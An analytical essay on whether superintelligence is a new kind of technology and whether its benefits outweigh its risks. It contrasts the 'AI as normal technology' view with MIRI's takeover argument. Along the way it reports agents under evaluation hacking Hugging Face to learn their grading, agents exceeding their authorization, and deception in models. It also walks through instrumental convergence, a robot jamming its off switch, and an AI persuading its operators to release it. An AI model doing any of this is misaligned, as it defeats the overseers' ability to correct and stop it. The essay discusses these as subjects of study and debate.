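# Is superintelligence a different kind of challenge from earlier technologies, and are its benefits worth its risks?

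## The two questions, and what separates a tool from an agent

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Nobody has built one, though several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that his company was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes this remark and notes that OpenAI's competitors are no less ambitious.

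Arguments about whether these companies should succeed usually mix two questions. The first is what sort of thing superintelligence would be. Steam engines, electricity and the internet changed how people lived, but they served whoever used them. A superintelligence might act on its own aims, which would make it different from them in kind as well as in power. The second question is whether the expected benefits, meaning each possible benefit weighted by its probability, exceed the expected harms.

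The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines superintelligence by ability alone. The definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was clever in only one narrow field. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect and are worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation. Kolt defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI *agents* that outperform humans. This makes the capacity to act part of the word's meaning and partly answers the first question before the argument begins, so the ability-only definition suits the dispute better.

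People who see continuity with the past usually have in mind a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that, to qualify, a technology must keep improving as well as have many uses. Fully general AI probably would qualify. But the label describes an invention's effect on the economy, so a system that acts for itself could also qualify.

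*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish it from misuse, where the system works as designed but a person uses it with bad intentions, and from systemic risk, where damage builds up as many systems and institutions interact. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scale alone does not make a catastrophe existential. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe three permanent outcomes: everyone dies; people survive but can never restore a viable civilization; or people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no meaningful influence over where civilization goes and no realistic way to regain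 it. They warn that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence for any of these outcomes. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

### Why neither answer settles the other

A person could consistently hold any of the four pairs of answers. An economist might expect superintelligence to spread through offices and factories much as electricity did, harming some people but making most richer, and conclude that it is an ordinary technology well worth having. A biosecurity official might agree that it is an ordinary tool that does what its user asks, but still want it stopped because some user will ask it for a pathogen.

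Believing that superintelligence is different in kind leaves the second question just as open. Bostrom calls superintelligence "radically different" from a tool, yet he sees nothing implausible in one whose ultimate goal is to serve humanity, and he lists the elimination of aging and disease among the technologies it would probably develop. He also describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Someone who accepts the difference in kind will judge superintelligence worth its risks if they think the first outcome is likely enough, and not worth them if they fear the second more.

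The answer to the first question affects both the risks and the benefits weighed in the second, but it doesn't determine which are greater. If a superintelligence would act on its own, misalignment becomes a much greater risk. The benefits also grow, since a system that can run a laboratory unaided is worth more than one that writes suggestions for the people who run it.

### A route on a screen and a car on the road

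In this debate, a *tool* is a system that produces information or carries out a specified operation, while a person decides what to do. An *agent* pursues an objective over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions itself.

Route-planning software can be part of a tool or an agent. On a phone, it computes the fastest way to a destination and draws it on a map. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined a tool in 2012 by much the same two steps, working out the best action and then showing it to a person. The driver decides whether to follow the route, and can turn around if it leads to a closed bridge. In a driverless car, the same software plans the route, but the car then chooses the lane and speed, decides when to brake and finds a way around the closed bridge.

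*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) uses the driverless taxi to explain why people would want an agent. The taxi could never serve the public efficiently if passengers had to specify every action, and it must avoid collisions in less time than it would take to consult a human. The passenger gains convenience by giving up control, so the car can act directly on a mistake that a driver might have caught on the screen.

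Many designs lie between a tool and an agent. A car might work out a detour and wait for the passenger to tap "yes", or it might take the detour and report it afterward. Engineers have graded automation like this for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) looks at the user's remaining role, which may be to operate the agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its riskier actions or only observe. The passenger is an approver if the car waits for her tap, and an observer if it reports afterward. Approval protects her only as far as she can judge the detour, and a passenger who doesn't know the city will approve almost any route. A report afterward is enough if the car took a wrong turn, but it comes too late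 to prevent a collision.

Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose a system's level of autonomy. They can make a very capable system ask before each step or let a weak one run unattended. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) want to limit that choice. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, and judge that systems over which people keep some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

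### Agency by degrees

The user's role is only part of the difference. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a program that does sums in the background all day without supervision is highly autonomous but can do very little, because sums are all it has access to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade AI agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. *Nature* published a version of the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

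*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. The scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At level 2 a person must stay ready to take over at any time; at level 4 the system does everything itself in certain circumstances; at level 5 it does everything without oversight.

*Efficacy* combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. The environment may be a simulation that someone can reset, a "mediated" one in which the system reaches the world only through people, or the physical world, where some effects are permanent. A system with slight powers in the physical world scores 3, the same as one with much greater powers that has to work through people. An AI that recommends trades and one that executes them may differ widely in efficacy even if they run identical calculations about the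 market.

*Goal complexity* ranges from jobs like switching off a light to ones like setting the interest rate for a national economy, which require balancing and ordering many sub-goals. At level 5, a system also generates its own goals. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can handle, from a single game to everything a human mind can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, two of them chatbots that newer models have since overtaken:

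| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a web browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy scale only as a heuristic. Still, more skill clearly does not always mean more agency. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but can affect only the game, while a driverless car, which does a job most adults can do, ranks above it in every column. Between the two chatbots, generality stayed at 3 and the other three scores rose, partly because the later model reasons better and partly because its makers connected it to tools. The same model can have very different profiles in different products. For example, a firm could turn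 a model that only gives advice into an agent by giving it the password to a brokerage account.

By definition, a superintelligence would score at or near the top for generality and be able to handle very complex problems. The definition doesn't specify its autonomy or efficacy. Much of the argument over whether it would differ in kind from earlier technologies depends on whether those two scores could stay low while its generality is at its highest, and whether the people building it would want them to.

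### Aims without a mind

In this argument, a machine can have aims of its own without having a mind that wants things. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals of present systems, as a passenger sets a destination, and that the systems have freedom only over sub-goals and plans. That freedom is enough for misalignment. If engineers train a car to shorten journeys, for example, it might learn to cut across a school playground because nothing in the training penalized that. The car would then be pursuing something its makers did not intend, and it would endanger the children whether or not it had any inner experience.

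Agency itself doesn't depend on a human-like mind either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a robot can find its way around a room without having human-like beliefs about it. Chai and Railton attribute a modest degree of agency to a robot vacuum cleaner and to the larva of a sponge. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light and finds a suitable place on the reef to settle.

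Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same reasoning to catastrophe, arguing that a system need not be conscious or hostile to cause a disaster, because its effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. Gaining resources or staying switched on could help a system achieve almost any objective, and such aims are usually called *instrumental goals*. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this does not mean every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped. Consciousness would matter to a separate moral question, whether people could wrong the machine.

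### What AI systems can do on their own in late 2026

AI agents can now carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision, most reliably where software can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January the leading model could finish five-hour software tasks about half the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure in November with a harder set of tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest models at about a working week. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's newest models designed three working electronic devices and translated the proof of Fermat's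 Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. Models do less well on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. People still do most of the high-level planning, although in several incidents in 2026 agents went well beyond what anyone had authorized.

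### The four positions

Four positions dominate the debate, and they do not match the four pairs of answers one to one. The first is that advanced AI is a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, and that its effects will arrive at the pace of its *diffusion*, or spread into everyday use, leaving people time to keep it under control. The second is that superintelligence is different in kind, because it could pursue aims its makers did not intend and outmatch them when they tried to stop it. The third is that the opportunity is as large as the disruption, so the gains in health and wealth justify accepting some danger. Advocates of the fourth, *tool AI*, would build very capable systems that advise or predict without acting on their own, and expect these to deliver much of the benefit at far less risk.

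## The case that advanced AI is a technology like others

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest statement of the first position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the title to describe current AI as a tool and to predict that it will remain one in the foreseeable future, with people able to keep control of it without drastic legislation or a technical breakthrough. They also use it to argue that people should treat AI as a tool and keep it one. They make this recommendation because they reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic decides what becomes of it. They accept that people could hand far more control to AI systems, and they argue against doing so.

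A "normal" technology, in their sense, can have large and unpredictable effects. Electricity and the internet are both examples, and both transformed the societies that adopted them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, posted in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. They deny that AI is something like a new species, to which the history of technology does not apply. They presume that old patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

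They describe what they consider the median outcome over the next few decades. They leave open what comes after, and don't claim that progress will stop. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would need, but futile to try to predict computers.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

The argument starts from a distinction between three stages of technological change. *Invention* produces a new method, *innovation* turns it into a product, and *diffusion* is the product's spread into use. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation) and law firms widely adopting the tool (diffusion).

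A company can release a better model overnight, but the later stages have their own speed limits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades, because a car can't safely learn from millions of crashes.

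Safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. Epic, a maker of hospital software, offered a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its successes in testing were cases doctors had already recognized. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to be slow with such products. Even where mistakes do little harm, organizations have to rearrange their work around a new technology, as factories did when they adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

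They also argue that if most harm comes from putting systems to use, people have many chances to notice trouble and respond, however fast the models improve. For the same reason, they write in their guide that no single release, whether a disappointment or a breakthrough, should make readers more or less sympathetic to their view.

### Why intelligence is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. This is their answer to people who expect superintelligence and argue that a sufficiently clever system would not wait for law firms to adopt it. A superb drug designed by an AI cures nobody until a company makes it, patients volunteer for trials and a regulator approves it. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show was named after the distinction: "Intelligence Isn't Power".

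Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to loss of control. They agree that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which aims to keep that power from leading to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

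Narayanan and Kapoor argue from human history that power doesn't come from brains alone. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have inherited knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They therefore think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. On this view, a system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still do no better than a team of people using it.

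They admit that chess is an exception, because a grandmaster paired with a chess program plays hardly better than the program alone. But they think few real-world tasks depend on speed of calculation as much as chess does. Where superhuman speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can perform, and skilled people are already near that limit.

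That leads to two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tie between the best human forecasters and the best machines would fit the first prediction, while a lead as large as the one chess programs have over people would refute it. Persuasion is harder to test. For example, one experiment measured whether a model could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being manipulated.

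The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed the limit was biological. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI can improve them further. That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but chess shows a problem with comparing AI to people who use AI. A team that includes an AI will never do much worse than the AI, because its members can always copy the AI's answer. If copying becomes their best strategy, the people add nothing. The comparison is reassuring only if, unlike in chess, people can still add something in most important work.

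### Control without relying on good values

If people using AI can keep up with AI acting alone, controlling it becomes a more familiar engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment and constant human approval as two extremes, each of limited use. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the system. Requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

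They look to other fields for methods in between. Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. Under *least privilege*, a rule from computer security, the agent could access only one account. A circuit breaker would halt all payments once the day's total passed a set amount. A delay before each transfer would let a clerk cancel a mistake, and a simpler, more reliable program could flag unusual payments for the clerk. None of these safeguards requires the agent to have good values. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people's work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory work shifted from manual labor toward running machines.

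They also expect markets to help, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, whereas Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license. But they acknowledge that markets didn't help in the same way with social media. Social harms are hard to trace to one company's feed, so competition rewarded feeds that held people's attention, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to follow the pattern of self-driving cars and others that of social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a substantial gap, because an army that fears being outpaced has a strong reason to let machines act without waiting for people.

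Narayanan and Kapoor take the same approach to misalignment. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible shoplifted to save time, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well in small jobs and badly in large ones, and they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. If detection fails, though, a good record in small jobs proves little, and their safety case has to rest on the external limits.

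Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that they think the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements could settle the matter.

### Policy for an uncertain future

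They doubt that anyone can foresee AI's effects in detail, so they want governments to aim for *resilience*, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it is less likely and does less damage. Phishing, in which criminals use fraudulent emails to steal passwords, shows why they would put most defenses outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

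People who fear superintelligence could support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's program, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and funding for research on risks. The two camps disagree about who should have powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and models that anyone can download, partly because dependence on a few systems makes everyone vulnerable to the same flaw, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing and export controls might help to contain one, but would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. They think that would worsen the risks they consider more likely, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy. They say compromise is unlikely to work. They would cautiously promote openness for now and be ready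 to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

### Models as libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly compare AI with machines, but a related argument compares it with institutions. In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, which let people draw on information that others have accumulated, as writing and print did. They said it is a mistake to think of these models mainly as intelligent agents.

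Farrell, a political scientist, returned to the idea in a November 2026 podcast interview, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay 2026). He compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, which give a simplified picture of a society too complex for anyone to grasp, much as a compressed photograph keeps the outline of a scene and loses detail. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A welfare form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing. The result can go beyond what any individual knows, though it still depends on what individuals wrote.

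This view explains chatbots better than agents. Even if a model is a summary of human writing, we can't infer from that how well it will follow instructions when it works as an agent. The comparison with institutions is also only partly reassuring, because markets crash and bureaucracies pursue targets that no longer serve a purpose, even though people designed the rules and staff the offices.

### Slow to arrive, but still ordinary?

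Many critics accept that AI will spread gradually but deny that this makes it normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting steady progress over a few decades toward systems that could replace people in much of what they do. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. The post asks what will be left for people once machines take over mental work too. If the answer is very little, the change would be unprecedented even if it came slowly, though people would have longer to prepare.

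In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) also objects to the word "normal", but for its rhetoric rather than because she thinks it underestimates AI's powers.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signaled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. Their central claim is that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology.

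The reply deals with the complaint about the word, but a claim that weak can't support everything Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. The guide also makes the strong claim that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't "even seem particularly hard". They say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader could accept one without the other. Slow adoption is good evidence for the economic argument, but the safety argument needs evidence that controls will hold against a capable system trying to get around them.

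An incident in 2026 tested that idea. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The guide had said that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but these agents were still being tested. A security engineer could fairly blame weak restrictions on their access, which would fit the normal-technology view. Even so, the agents gained power that nobody had meant to give them, which Narayanan and Kapoor count on people to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a 13,000-word essay that they presented as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

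### If AI could improve itself

The journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI in May 2026, and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He described a rival view centered on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. Narayanan repeated the condition in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

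He still doubts that self-improvement would lead straight to superintelligence. A system could get better at designing AI without matching the full range of human abilities, transforming the economy or surpassing humanity. New drugs would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Some limits would be absolute. For example, chaos in the atmosphere makes a precise weather forecast a year ahead impossible for any intelligence. These limits are good reasons to expect benefits to take time, but weaker reasons to expect safety, because a system that had escaped control would not wait for a regulator's approval, and breaking into a computer network does not require predicting a chaotic system like the weather.

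The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. That possibility challenges the prediction that people will keep the supervisory jobs. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who leave the lifting to the machine but stay in control of it. If an AI could run the crane just as well, employers would need some other reason to keep the operator. Narayanan agrees that people are not guaranteed to stay in control. He says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if those systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. His argument then relies less on predicting that people will stay in charge than on urging them to insist on it.

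### The assistant that would change his mind

Narayanan has reportedly said that he would change his mind if a general-purpose assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be evidence against the original essay's claim that a gap between capability and reliability holds agents back, even in fairly low-stakes work such as booking travel, and that developers have to close the gap one application at a time.

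As of December 2026, such an assistant exists only in part. Agents can handle long software jobs, but their reliability has lagged. In a July talk, Narayanan explained why an accuracy score can hide unreliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, so a company could safely give it those seven. Or it might fail 30% of the time on any task, so the company would have to check everything. His team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

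He concluded that, for now, an agent can have any two of these three properties, but not all of them: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling high-stakes jobs. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the gap may have narrowed. But six leading models failed to meet Epoch AI's staff standard, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

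## The case that superintelligence is different in kind because it could act for itself

In 2003, Bostrom had already rejected Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption that AI will follow old patterns. Under the heading "Superintelligence Is Different", he denied that it would be "just another technology" and gave eight reasons not to predict its arrival by extrapolating from earlier inventions. Most of them would apply even to a system that only answered questions and left the rest to people:

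| Bostrom's claim about superintelligence | Would it hold for a system that only gives answers? |
|---|---|
| It may be the last invention people need to make | Mostly, though people would have to carry out its designs |
| It speeds up progress in every other field | Yes, as fast as human laboratories can work |
| It leads to more advanced superintelligence | Yes, if engineers apply its suggestions |
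| Copies cost almost nothing beyond the hardware | Yes, as with any software |
| It may emerge from human-level AI within days | Possibly, but waiting for engineers would slow it down |
| It could act as an autonomous agent | No |
| Its motives need not be humanlike | No, since it would pursue no aims |
| Its psyche need not be humanlike, so it may make mistakes no person would | Yes, because its answers could contain such mistakes |

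Six of the eight describe a very powerful technology, but not necessarily a new kind. Companies already copy software at almost no cost, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The claim that superintelligence differs in kind rests on the other two, agency and motives, which also make the first six more dangerous. For example, a thousand copies of an agent with the wrong aim would all work toward that aim, while copies of an adviser would only produce more advice.

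Bostrom thought specialized systems might remain tools, but wrote that a general superintelligence "would be capable of" independent initiative. That wording leaves open whether people would have to let it use that capability. He doubted that they could confine it, though, because even on an isolated computer, able only to exchange text with its operators, it might talk them into releasing it.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal would keep it. A system whose goal is to cure diseases, for example, would cure fewer of them if it rewrote itself to want something else, so it would judge the change a mistake. By the same reasoning, a friendly goal would last and a harmful one would be hard to correct. Bostrom noted that the argument may not apply to people, whose desires compete and shift. It would also apply less to an AI with similarly mixed motives.

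Bostrom nevertheless ended the paper by concluding that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He assumed that someone would build it sooner or later if it was feasible, and he feared weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn, whereas if superintelligence came first and went well, it could help remove the danger from nanotechnology. This argument holds only if waiting would do little to make superintelligence itself safer. If ten more years of research halved the chance of disaster, for example, the delay could easily be worth the extra exposure to nanotechnology. Bostrom did not say how to choose between care and speed when they conflict.

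### The takeover argument in four premises

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the subject for two decades, shares many of Bostrom's premises but gives the opposite advice. It wants nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that they can do so without destroying humanity. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from 2025, sets out the reasoning. In the same year MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, made the case at greater length in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has four main premises:

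1. A system capable enough to count as a superintelligence will plan toward goals and persist when it meets obstacles.
2. Current training methods do not reliably fix which goals it ends up with.
3. Resources and continued operation are useful for achieving most goals.
4. In a conflict, a planner far more capable than people would prevail.

If all four hold, a superintelligence made with current methods would probably take over resources that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy their forests because they want the land. MIRI regards this as what separates superintelligence from earlier technologies. Whoever builds a conventional weapon can normally use it, and the weapon doesn't work against its owner.

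### Why a useful system would persist

MIRI defends the first premise by arguing that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. It uses "goal-oriented behavior" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, without any feelings about winning. If an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it play more gently.

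In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider how much persistence a medical AI would need. It might cure Alzheimer's disease with a few good guesses about drugs. Cancer would probably take a deeper understanding of biology. They expect that curing aging would require an AI to be dogged and strategic, working out what it needed to learn and changing its plans when they failed.

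That is a good argument that a system would persist within a job, but it does not show that the system would carry a goal of its own from one job to the next. Soares's post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the stronger claim that skill at long tasks and behavior that looks like desire are more or less the same thing. A reader replied that a system could be good at working out which action would maximize X without wanting X, since it might be just as good at working out how to maximize Y. Route-planning software, for example, can find a route to any destination without preferring one. Once engineers connect it to a car, however, the car will keep heading for whatever destination the passenger last entered. A system without lasting aims of its own could still do harm during a single long task.

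It is also unclear whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the models' errors into bias and variance. *Bias* is the consistent part, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and *variance* is the part that changes between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 to 1, and a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal should score near 0.

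On science questions, coding jobs and safety tests, incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, scatter made up at least as large a share of their errors as it did for smaller versions, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal.

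These results count against the picture of AI as a single-minded optimizer, but they don't refute the premise. The models date from 2025 and could not do the week-long jobs that the latest ones can. Combining several attempts reduced the scatter, so a company could pay for extra attempts to get more consistent results. The measure also compares separate attempts at a task, so an agent that pursued a different wrong goal each time would score as highly incoherent, even if every attempt was purposeful and harmful.

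### What training settles

The second premise rests on how developers make models. Training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's outputs score better. Developers don't write rules for how the model should behave, and although they can see the scores, they can't read the model's goals from its weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which favored people who found energy-rich food and so gave them a taste for sugar. That taste led people to energy-rich food until they could make sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise acquire a different aim that happens to go with approval during training. The difference would show only when the AI had more control over its surroundings. MIRI adds that a system can do well on an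 ethics test by giving the answers its developers want, without sharing their values.

Dog breeding may be a better comparison than evolution, because breeders check their results. They notice which animals bite, avoid breeding from them and mostly get friendly dogs. Developers can also test a model for the traits they want and retrain it if it lacks them. How reassuring this is depends on whether the tests resemble the situations that matter. Dogs can't seize power, so breeders have never had to test how they would behave if they could. MIRI argues that developers can't safely run that test on a superintelligence, because the test would have to include a real opportunity to seize power.

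In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that some misalignment is likely and asks how bad it would be. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A catastrophe would require an AI that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that valued something else enough to outweigh it. The usual examples of failed training come from much simpler systems. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

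Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a superintelligence would be unlikely to misread an instruction so crudely. The exchange is weaker evidence about a superintelligence's motives, since a model can describe the right choice and still make a different one when it has tools and a deadline.

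The second premise is sound if it means that developers can't be sure what goals they have produced. But MIRI expects those goals to be bad enough to ruin humanity in nearly every case, and the comparison with evolution doesn't establish this. Evolution gave people a sweet tooth, but it also gave most parents a lasting concern for their children.

### How fetching coffee leads to guarding an off switch

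*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 if it brings the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.9. Spending a few seconds jamming the switch first raises that to almost 1, so the robot jams the switch. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, and staying switched on helps its score only until the coffee arrives.

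By the same arithmetic, the robot has a reason to collect a spare battery and to stop anyone from reprogramming it to fetch tea. All of these are instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to the book, compares them to fuel, which almost every driver needs whatever the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the word "almost" because they think a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible.

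If engineers deduct half a point for jamming the switch, leaving it alone becomes the better plan, by 0.9 to 0.5. But they would also have to anticipate other ways the robot could keep the switch from being used, such as taking a route where nobody can reach it. The example identifies an incentive that some designs create by default and that may be harder to correct than it looks. We can't infer from it how strong the incentive would be in a system with many other goals.

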